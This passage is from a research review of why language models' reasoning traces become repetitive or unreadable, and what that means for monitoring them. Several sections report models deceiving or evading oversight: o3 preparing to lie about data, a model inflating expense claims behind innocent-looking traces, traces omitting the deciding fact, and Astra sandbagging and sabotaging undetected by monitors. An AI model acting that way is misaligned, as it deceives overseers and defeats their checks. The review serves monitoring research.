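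They used this early stage to predict statement loops. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score $x_i$ for how much the internal state resembles a loop, and a running total adds up the excess over a normal level $r$:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

The method raises an alarm when a run of suspicious sentences pushes the total over a threshold, while the effect of a single suspicious sentence soon fades. It caught 64% to 76% of loops in the eight models tested, typically about 40 sentences before the text began to repeat, and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. About half of the test traces contained loops, far more than usual. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, produced statement loops in only 6.7% of its AIME responses. At that rate, fewer than one in five alarms would be correct, given the method's 74% detection rate and 24% false-alarm rate for this model.

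### Word Salad Chopper

Repetition is easier to detect once it has begun. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) splits a trace into chunks at its blank lines and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It labels a chunk "word salad" if its similarity to an earlier chunk is at least 0.99. This high threshold catches mainly near-copies, so it usually wouldn't flag a second check that uses a different method.

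With greedy decoding on GPQA Diamond, word salad made up 57% to 63% of the tokens from three distilled R1 models. It seldom stopped once it set in. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 13% of chunks were word salad before the first sustained run began, and 96% were afterward. At a temperature of 0.6, the share afterward was 43% on GPQA Diamond and 22% on MATH-500, so the model often returns to normal text with ordinary sampling.

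Comparing every chunk with all the earlier ones is too slow to do while the model is writing, so Xie and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize word salad from the network's internal state alone, read at the blank line that ends each chunk. They used 1,000 traces per model. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.6, the classifier was right for 94% of chunks on GPQA Diamond and 78% on AIME 2025. The internal state represents the recent text, so we would expect it to change when that text begins to repeat. This is a simpler explanation of the result than Xie and colleagues' description of the models as "self-aware" of their loops.

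The complete method, Word Salad Chopper, checks each chunk as the model finishes it. After two word-salad chunks in a row, it cuts the trace just before them, adds a prompt to continue, and gives the model a fixed number of tokens to finish. When Xie and colleagues only cut the traces, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.8% to 78.2%. Letting the model continue after the cut brought it back to 89.7%.

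The method shortened responses most where loops were most common. With greedy decoding on GPQA Diamond, it cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, responses went from 6,201 tokens to 5,345 with no change in accuracy. On AIME 2025, responses became 20% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Some models started looping again after the cut, and the fixed allowance then limited the wasted tokens. The Chopper doesn't change the model's tendency to loop, and each new model needs its own classifier.

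## When traces become unreadable

When a model repeats a check four times, each check is still easy to follow, but it is hard to find the sentence that decided the answer. In other traces the sentences themselves stop making sense, like "cnt-fin marg six tidy hence" in the invented trace about multiples of 7. Researchers often use a single legibility score for both problems. There is much less evidence that RLVR causes strange wording than that it tolerates long traces.

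### Buried steps and broken sentences

The research post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* includes a DeepSeek-R1 trace that is hard to read only because it is long. The task is to find the product of four chemical reactions. The model works through the four steps and names a product. Most of the trace then deals with how the atoms are arranged in space, although it includes several remarks that the question may not require this. A chemist could check any sentence in the trace, but would have to read to the end to learn whether the answer had changed.

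Long traces take users a long time to read. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes around 13,000 tokens on an AIME 2025 problem, which is very roughly 10,000 words, or forty minutes of reading. When the wording is strange, users can't follow the explanation even if they read more slowly. Another model may not be able to explain it either. When the researcher Arun Jose asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage, it replied only that it was confused.

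Developers read traces to find out what training has taught a model, and also use them as training data. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* points out that weaker models must be able to understand a strong model's traces to learn from them or monitor them. Long traces take more compute to process, and garbled ones may teach a weaker model to write garbled traces too.

An overseer reads traces for signs of misconduct, usually with the help of a second model called a monitor. OpenAI has said that monitoring traces helped its researchers reduce misaligned behavior, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). Long traces take more computation to monitor, and a single incriminating line is easier to miss in them. Gibberish is easy to flag, but the overseer can't tell from the flag whether the passage hides a plan or is just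 noise. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that a developer may not want to reject every flagged answer if models do better work when they write this way.

### Fourteen models on GPQA Diamond

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure the problem. He ran 14 models on the GPQA Diamond science questions, removing the answer choices to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models from Anthropic. The other four, included for comparison, were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

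OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each trace, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. Jose also cut R1's traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each one scored separately. In one trace, R1 considers how many products form when a bromobenzene compound reacts with sodium amide. The trace opens in ordinary English. A chunk that scored 5 contains "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", which a chemist can still decode by ignoring the word "Sibelius". A chunk that scored 8 contains "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", and shortly afterwards R1 puts its answer, 2, in a box.

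Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible traces, but each returned to clear prose for its final answer. Average illegibility scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Model size didn't explain the differences. Qwen3's results were harder to interpret because its developers had fine-tuned it on clean traces twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning.

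Traces usually started out legible and became less so toward the end. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose normalized the scores by length to account for harder questions drawing longer traces. He doubted that the models were simply losing coherence in long texts, because they became coherent again as soon as they wrote the answer. He suggested that each odd token moves the text further from anything the model was trained on, which makes the next odd token more likely.

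### The hosting provider

R1's weights are public, so many companies run copies of it. Jose accessed the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to such companies, and his R1 requests went to one called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal and rarely seen a garbled trace, suspected a faulty server. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three samples of each and the same judge, but sent the requests to Novita instead of Targon.

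| Host | Average score | Scored 5 or more | Scored 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.31 | 34.9% | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.28 | 0.5% | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper gives 29.4% for the share of Targon traces at the top of the scale. That figure could not be recovered from his shared data, but either number is far above zero.)

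No Novita trace scored above 5. Different compression probably doesn't explain this, because both hosts appear to have stored the model's weights in the same 8-bit format. Nobody has identified the fault. The best evidence that it was Targon's is accuracy, since a damaged copy of a model should do worse, and Targon's did. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. That comparison is somewhat biased in Novita's favor because it selects questions on which Targon's samples had gone badly, but the difference over all 100 questions doesn't have this problem.

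*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports another failed replication. Its worst R1 trace was the chemistry one described above, which scored 5. The judge gave Jose's original traces the same scores as before, so a change in the judge can't explain the discrepancy. The essay *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026) describes a less formal attempt, in which its author read hundreds of traces from several open models and found nothing like Jose's examples.

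Jose found the Novita result "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident. He had also noticed that a low temperature reduces illegible text. This creates a problem for developers, because Pipis and colleagues found that low temperatures make models loop.

The contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is therefore no longer strong evidence about reinforcement learning, because a bad server alone could produce it. A bad server could also explain the decline in readability late in traces, because each garbled token becomes part of the input for the next one. The readable final answers fit this explanation less well, since in nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured servers garble R1's answers as well as its traces.

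The scores are also hard to interpret. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* found that different judge models gave different scores with the same prompt, and that GPT-4o marked traces down for switching into Chinese even when the Chinese made sense. GPT-4o also marked traces down when the model was openly confused, although a reader can follow confused reasoning. In the Novita run, one of the judge's reasons for a score of 5 was "repetitive explanations", which is a complaint about length, so an average score of 3 or 4 could reflect tedious but readable English as well as occasional gibberish.

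### Why the Claude models looked different

Anthropic's training makes it hard to tell whether the Claude models' readable traces show that reinforcement learning on correctness can leave a trace's language intact. According to the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, the company directly supervised traces during reinforcement learning in models before Claude 4.5, and later models first learned from the earlier ones' traces. Some supervision was accidental. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders could see the trace in 8% of training episodes for three later models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

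Outsiders also don't always see the original text. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3 when reasoning?* points out that Anthropic's interface returns a summary of the reasoning for Claude 4 models, though the system card for Sonnet 4.5 says this happens in only a small minority of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no summarizer and was still much easier to read than OpenAI's o1. So summaries can't fully explain why Claude's reasoning is easier to read, but the supervision might. Jose raises another possibility, that the Claude models had received less RLVR for long reasoning than their competitors.

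### Testing whether models use the text

Even if garbled text is rarer than Jose thought, it would matter a great deal if models reasoned in it. To test whether QwQ does, he cut off each trace where it reached a score of 6 or more, gave the legible part to a fresh copy of the model, closed the reasoning and made the copy answer. Wrong answers rose by 36%.

The cut removed everything after that point, including any legible reasoning, and forced the model to answer before it had finished. Such a cut can lower accuracy even when much of the removed text is repetition. When Xie and colleagues cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces where word salad set in, its wrong answers on GSM8K more than doubled, and letting the model continue from the cut reversed the increase. The 36% rise could therefore occur even if the gibberish does nothing. A fairer test would cut legible traces at the same positions, or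 delete only the garbled passages and keep what follows.

Deleting passages also causes a problem, because the model then has to continue from text it would not have written. Jose mentions earlier work in which paraphrasing the traces used for distillation lowered performance by 3% to 4%, which gives a rough idea of the effect a seemingly harmless edit can have.

His other test compares attempts at the same question. He sampled 100 QwQ traces for each question and correlated legibility with whether the answer was right. The average correlation was 0.061, so legibility accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. More legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others. Chance could explain this difference, since with 100 samples per question it would produce correlations of about 0.1 in either direction.

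This is decent evidence that illegible reasoning isn't better than ordinary language, but weaker evidence that the text does nothing. If a model produces gibberish mainly on attempts that are already going badly, the gibberish could help those attempts and still show no advantage, just as a useful "wait" can look harmful. The researcher who ran the second replication gave QwQ complete traces and sampled several answers from each. The more illegible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

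### Artifact, leftover or code

Jose considers three explanations. The text may be an *artifact* of unstable training, noise that the model emits for no interesting reason. It may be *vestigial*, meaning that it carries none of the reasoning but training has kept it anyway. Or it may be a *hidden code*, in which the model packs information into strings that only look like nonsense. They lead to different predictions:

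| Explanation | Delete only the garbled text | Swap it for other tokens of equal length | Garbled against legible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | No loss | No loss | No better, possibly worse |
| Vestigial, as extra computing time | Loss | No loss | About equal |
| Vestigial, as a cue for the next step | Loss | Loss | About equal |
| Hidden code | Loss | Loss | Better, if the code is more efficient |

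Jose thinks a hidden code is unlikely, because it should have made the garbled traces more accurate and because the Claude models performed very well with legible ones. He also rejects the explanation that the garbling is just an artifact, because cutting the garbled text hurt accuracy. But that result is too weak to rule out an artifact, for the reasons above, and the failed replications make one look more likely than it did in 2025. For R1, the artifact may have come from the server rather than from training.

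The idea of vestigial reasoning comes from an essay by Caleb Biddulph, who concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't make every token of a trace useful, though he had expected it to. His main example is a loan task in which the model approves or denies applications and a secret rule, such as approving all Canadians, determines the reward. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by luck, after a trace that may discuss income or job history. The reward reinforces both the approval and whatever the trace discussed. Over time the model learns the link between nationality and reward. It may state the link in the trace or apply it in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network to produce the next token. Once it can reliably apply the link in a single pass, the trace no longer affects the reward, so nothing pushes the model to improve the trace or drop it. In terms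 of the Price equation, the covariance between the habit and the reward has fallen to zero, and the habit stays at whatever level it had reached.

Andy Arditi, whose team built the loan experiment, checked this by telling the trained model to answer immediately. It gave mostly the same answers as before. Accuracy dropped slightly, which Biddulph attributes to the unfamiliar prompt.

The same logic can make a trace misleading without any intent to hide. In one version of the task, the secret rule was to approve applicants whose net income was *below* zero. A model that mentions income will normally argue for approving the richer applicants, which loses reward here. Traces that never mention income earn more reward, so training reinforces them, and the finished model leaves out the one fact that decides its answers. Another researcher described a similar result in which a model, after being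 penalized for openly planning to lie, inflated expense claims while writing innocent-looking traces. It kept inflating them when the trace was deleted.

The loan task can be solved without reasoning, but competition mathematics cannot, so Biddulph's account can explain surplus text in a trace but not the whole trace. The surplus text he describes is also readable English. Jose extends the idea to gibberish by suggesting that odd tokens still help the model, perhaps by giving it additional forward passes or by prompting the next step. He cites a finding that reinforcement learning can work better when it updates only the fifth of tokens the model is least certain about, which tend to connect one line of thought to the next. Training might then refine these connecting tokens and neglect the wording around them, though no experiment has yet shown this.

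### Producing gibberish deliberately

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a group in SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research, tried to produce unreadable traces in small models to study them. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the 7B version with GRPO, mostly on GSM8K, and varied the pressures on the models' language. Grok 4 Fast rated the readability of the responses from 0 to 100.

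Raising the sampling temperature was the most effective way to make traces unreadable. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text, several runs produced traces full of nonsense words while accuracy held steady or rose. Little or nothing strange appeared at 1.3 or without the bonus. Some words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across runs with different random seeds.

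Raising the sampling temperature can make irrelevant tokens much more likely. Suppose a model gives the sensible next token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over a thousand irrelevant ones. At a temperature of 1.3, the program picks an irrelevant token about 13% of the time, and at 1.5 about 32%. Nearly every rollout then contains stray words, including the rollouts that earn the reward. The model can learn to avoid stray words by giving sensible tokens an even higher probability, and it can also learn to ignore them when they appear.

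The models seem to have learned to keep reasoning despite the nonsense words. The passages between those words were coherent, and everything needed to reach the answer stayed readable. At most, a nonsense word replaced a name or the phrase that introduces a step. In a longer run on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger and harder collection, the nonsense words appeared this time without the bonus and persisted even when the researchers returned the temperature to 1.

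They also gave the KL term a negative coefficient, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference model. The models kept solving the problems but then added junk. One response calculated the right answer and followed it with hundreds of punctuation marks. Adding junk after the solution is the easiest way to earn this reward, because it increases the divergence without putting the answer at risk. With a temperature of 0.3 and a coefficient of −0.05, the responses often stayed normal to the end of training, presumably because the model rarely sampled any junk for the reward to reinforce.

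The models could not explain the strange tokens when asked, which is more consistent with noise than with a code. The group also tried tight token budgets, which produced guessing and terse reasoning but no working shorthand. The models were small and had already learned to reason from R1, and the group calls the pressures it applied somewhat unrealistic. One reader of the post expected a model trained for longer to start using its gibberish, simply because it was there. The group agrees that this could happen, and its runs were too short to rule it out.

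### "Disclaim disclaim" and other OpenAI idioms

The best evidence for strange wording in a major model comes from OpenAI. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published traces from the reasoning model o3, including one in which it prepares to lie about scientific data. *How AI is learning to think in secret* quotes the line "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Apollo and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found similar fragments, such as "parted disclaim marinade", in later OpenAI models. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the words o3 often uses, including "marinade" and "illusions".

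These words are common in the traces, not limited to a few odd transcripts that researchers picked out. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text. The strange words were also more frequent on GPQA science questions than in the tests for scheming, so the unusual test scenarios didn't cause them. Some have a stable meaning. For example, the model uses "watchers" for the humans overseeing it, and a monitor given this definition can rate a passage as more suspicious than the same passage in plain English.

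It is less clear that the verifiable reward makes traces unreadable. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, says that repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim" came almost entirely from safety training that OpenAI applied after the main reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the traces were less degenerate, but familiar words had already taken on new meanings. Schoen expects this drift in meaning by default when only outcomes earn reward. nostalgebraist replies that even the earlier o3 traces are harder to read than those of any other model, including R1-Zero and several systems more capable than o3, which suggests something particular to OpenAI's training. The disagreement is hard to settle because most companies don't disclose whether they trained their models' traces to read well. GPT-5 may add little independent evidence,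 since OpenAI could have started its training from o3's traces.

Language mixing has also increased. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, up from 0.016% in GPT-5. The share is still small, and Apollo found that the foreign words usually made sense in context. They appeared more often when the model was stuck in a loop.

Terse wording can look like the beginnings of a private language when it isn't one. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As a trace goes on, the model drops verbs and spaces and shortens the animals' names. DeepSeek had trained it with a length penalty, but the abbreviations did not always save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens where the version with full words took 89. The model also wrote 也不知到 for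 也不知道 ("don't know either"), a mistake people make when typing Chinese phonetically, because the last characters sound the same. Both details suggest that the model was imitating hasty human notes rather than using a code built for efficiency.

### Models released in 2026

Developers' reports from 2026 describe traces that are denser but mostly still make sense. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, as quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, reports "some increase in illegible thinking relative to other recent models". It describes this thinking as occasional, highly compressed and seldom impossible to understand, and reports the same behavior in Mythos Preview. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), describes Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than earlier models' reasoning. The exception that Jose found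 for Claude may be weakening.

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the trace. It can fall while the prose stays clear, because a fluent trace can leave out evidence of misbehavior, and a legibility score wouldn't reveal the omission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls what appears in its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

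In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize describes a compact algebraic notation that Astra devised for its notes while playing ARC-AGI-3, the organization's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving two colored mechanisms in order, and "9−=(39,4)" records where to click to shorten another. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Someone who doesn't know the game couldn't understand them, but anyone who knows its rules can work them out, as with chess notation.

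These are notes the model chose to keep, not its full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on such notes and 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its private reasoning from one request to the next. In Bold Data's *GPT-6 Astra*, one user shows a message between two Astra threads with many words run together and calls it "dense word-soup", but a single screenshot is weak evidence of how often this happens.

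A change in architecture could make the wording of traces matter less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. The experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until the reasoning steps no longer appear as text.

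## Whether the reward makes language drift unavoidable

Language models learn to write like people during pretraining, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) credits with keeping reasoning traces readable by default. The paper warns that training on outcomes alone might stop encouraging readable text, especially as developers scale up such training. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) formalizes this warning in three theorems. It argues that RLVR lets a model's language drift any distance from human language, that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not, and that any limit on this drift also limits the reward a model can earn. If the last claim held in practice, developers would have to give up some accuracy to keep traces readable. The proofs appear sound, but they use a measure of drift that can rise just because a model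 makes fewer mistakes.

### Measuring the distance from human language

Language drift happens when a model's wording moves away from ordinary human language during training. A mild example from Sullivan and Koller, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

To measure drift, they imagine a distribution $P$ of what people would write. For each question $x$, it gives a probability to every combination of a trace $z$ and an answer $y$. Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs only need it to exist. The drift of a model $\pi$ is the expected KL divergence from human language to the model:

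$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

Drift compares how likely a person and the model are to give the same response to a question. It is the average, over questions and human responses to them, of the logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability to the model's, measured in nats. A model that writes exactly as people do has a drift of zero.

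Drift is an average over human responses, so it is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write. It depends much less on whether the model writes things that people never would. If a model imitates people perfectly half the time and writes gibberish the other half, it is half as likely as people to write any given human response, so its drift is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats.

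*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and the model came to open its responses consistently with "Alright, I have this problem". If one person in a hundred starts with "Alright" and a model does so 99.9% of the time, that word alone adds about 6.8 nats to this measure. A harmless, readable verbal tic can therefore count for ten times as much as writing gibberish half the time.

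### What RLVR and fine-tuning allow

Theorem 1 is that drift during RLVR has no upper limit. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller take the trace that people are least likely to write for each question, and imagine a model $\pi^*$ that always writes this trace and then gives the right answer. They mix it with the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\Big)\,\pi^*$$

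As $n$ grows, the mixture's reward never falls, because $\pi^*$ always answers correctly. The probability of every response except the strange one approaches zero, so drift goes to infinity.

Because Sullivan and Koller define an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, their proof doesn't require any training algorithm to find this path. A run can jump straight from the original model to the mixture. Drift would be infinite even without a strange trace if the model always wrote the same clear derivation for a question, because every other derivation would have zero probability. Drift also grows slowly, by at most $\ln(n+1)$, so the original model's share has to fall to about one in a million to add 14 nats.

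Sullivan and Koller prove in Theorem 2 that drift during SFT does have a finite limit. They assume that the examples, which include traces, come from a fixed source that gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. They also assume that the model's cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly it imitates the examples, never rises above its starting value. Cross-entropy would become infinite if the model stopped writing some human response altogether, so no human response can disappear, which keeps drift finite.

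The limit in the proof may be too large to matter. It depends on the largest ratio, over all possible responses, between a response's probability under human language and its probability under the training data. If each token of some 100-token trace is half as likely under the training data as under human language, the ratio for that trace is $2^{100}$, and the limit is at least $10^{30}$ nats. A model that learned from garbled traces could write garbled traces and stay well within the limit. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task, since the theorems compare only the theoretical maximums.

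### Whether a limit on drift costs accuracy

Theorem 3 has the most serious implications. For every limit $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher expected reward $R$:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}R(\pi)$$

The proof relies on people sometimes giving wrong answers, so that $P$ gives those answers some probability. A model with the highest possible reward never gives them, which makes its drift infinite. The best model under a finite limit on drift must therefore sometimes be wrong, and mixing in a little of the highest-reward model would raise its reward. The mixture must exceed the limit, because the original model was already the best within it.

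None of this depends on what the traces look like. Drift is the sum of a part that comes from the traces and a part that comes from the answers that follow them:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,z))\big]$$

Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, whichever trace they write, and give one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A model writes each trace with the same probability as people do but gives that wrong answer with a lower probability $w$. The trace part is zero, and the answer part is $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{1-w}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{w}$.

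| Wrong answers | Accuracy | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.31 |
| 1% | 99% | 1.18 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.09 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 3.01 |

When the model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, its drift rises from about 1.2 to 3.0 nats, even though its traces haven't changed. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't show that readable traces reduce accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this is still language drift. Their example is a task that people usually fail, where most human traces contain a mistake and end in a wrong answer. If a model kept writing those mistaken traces but followed them with right answers, its words could no longer mean what they mean to people.

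That point is fair for a model that keeps the flawed traces, but a model can also stop writing them. Suppose one person in a thousand solves a problem, with a clear derivation, and the model learns to write such derivations 99% of the time. Its drift is about 4.6 nats, and this time it comes from the traces. Yet a person could have written any of these derivations. The model has become better at mathematics, and the improvement appears in the measure as a change in language.

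The conflict disappears if one measures drift only against people who answered the question correctly. A model that writes the traces those people write, and gives their answer, has no drift by this measure and gets a perfect score.

Accuracy and readability could still conflict because a network has limited size and limited room to write, and the most accurate traces it can produce within those limits may not be readable. Theorem 3 can't settle this because it covers all probability distributions, not just those a network can learn. Sullivan and Koller also say they haven't established how much drift a useful level of reward requires, and that some tasks may need very little. They plan to add an experiment on Theorem 3 but have not yet run one.

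The evidence is mixed on whether keeping a model's language consistent and legible reduces its accuracy. Sullivan and Koller note that DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy when it was rewarded for keeping to one language, but they doubt that mixing languages is drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy. Jose found a near-zero correlation between legibility and correctness in QwQ's traces, which doesn't suggest a trade-off either.

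*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* offers some support for a tradeoff between accuracy and legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito gave partial traces from 12 open models to weaker models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. Stronger models may skip steps that weaker ones need. But Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and its traces helped the most, so a model can be accurate and still produce traces that help weaker models.

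### Why training tends to stay close to the base model

Theorem 1 concerns what RLVR permits, and Sullivan and Koller say explicitly that RLVR does not in itself cause drift. They cite *RL's Razor* as a reason to expect little drift. In that paper, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning favors the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model.

The model learns from its own samples. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in plain English 20% of the time and correctly in garbled English 0.1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If training removes the wrong responses and keeps the rest in proportion, plain English makes up 99.5% of what is left. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always right, this filtered one is closest to the base model. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient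 methods such as PPO and GRPO converge to the always-correct solution closest to the base model, among those the model can represent.

Their experiments support the idea. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, rewarding only success and using no KL term. With GRPO, the model learned the new tasks and kept nearly all of its older skills, while SFT made it forget much more. On the science questions, they compared four training methods. The two that used the model's own samples changed the model less than the two that used fixed examples, whether or not the method penalized wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the difference to training on the model's own samples, not to choices such as a KL term.

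Shenfeld and colleagues also say that SFT can end up arbitrarily far from the base model. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because they mean that a developer could choose examples from anywhere, whereas Theorem 2 assumes a fixed source of examples and is about distance from human language.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The proof in *RL's Razor* uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which averages over what the trained model writes, while Sullivan and Koller average over what people write. The filtered model in the example never gives a wrong answer, so its drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's measure, even though it writes nothing that the base model wouldn't.

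### Sharpening and new behavior

A model can stay close to its base model during training only if the base model already produces solutions that training can reinforce. Making such solutions more likely is called sharpening, and researchers disagree about whether RLVR does anything more.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with RLVR did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when $k$ was large. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model had solved and found at least one valid trace for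 24 of the 25.

Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between a base model and its RLVR version can depend on a small number of token choices. They generated responses with Qwen3-4B-Base but substituted the RLVR model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the full gain. However, a method that only exaggerated the base model's own preferences did not improve accuracy on AIME, so sharpening in that narrow sense can't explain the result.

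Other papers find signs of new behavior. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but had one by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can combine simple skills into solutions that the base model lacked. But *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both views may be right, and that RLVR may sharpen existing behavior where the base model already succeeds and produce new behavior near the limit of what it can do.

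Sullivan and Koller base their hypothesis on this distinction. If a task is familiar, training can elicit a solution that the base model can already produce, in the language the base model already uses. If the task is novel, the model has to find new behavior, and because the reward doesn't depend on the trace, that behavior may include changes in language. They predict that drift will appear mainly on novel tasks, which are also the ones that developers most need RLVR for.

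### The GSM8K experiments

To test the prediction, they trained three base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The grade-school problems in GSM8K are hard for models this small, so they can stand in for a novel task, and GSM8K includes written solutions to use as SFT training data. They trained each model five times with DAPO and five times with SFT, for 30 runs in total.

Sharpening was easier to identify because the base models, after answering a question, invented more questions and answered those too. The program graded only the last answer, so a model could raise its score just by learning to stop after the first.

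| Model | Base, first answer right | Base, last answer right | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

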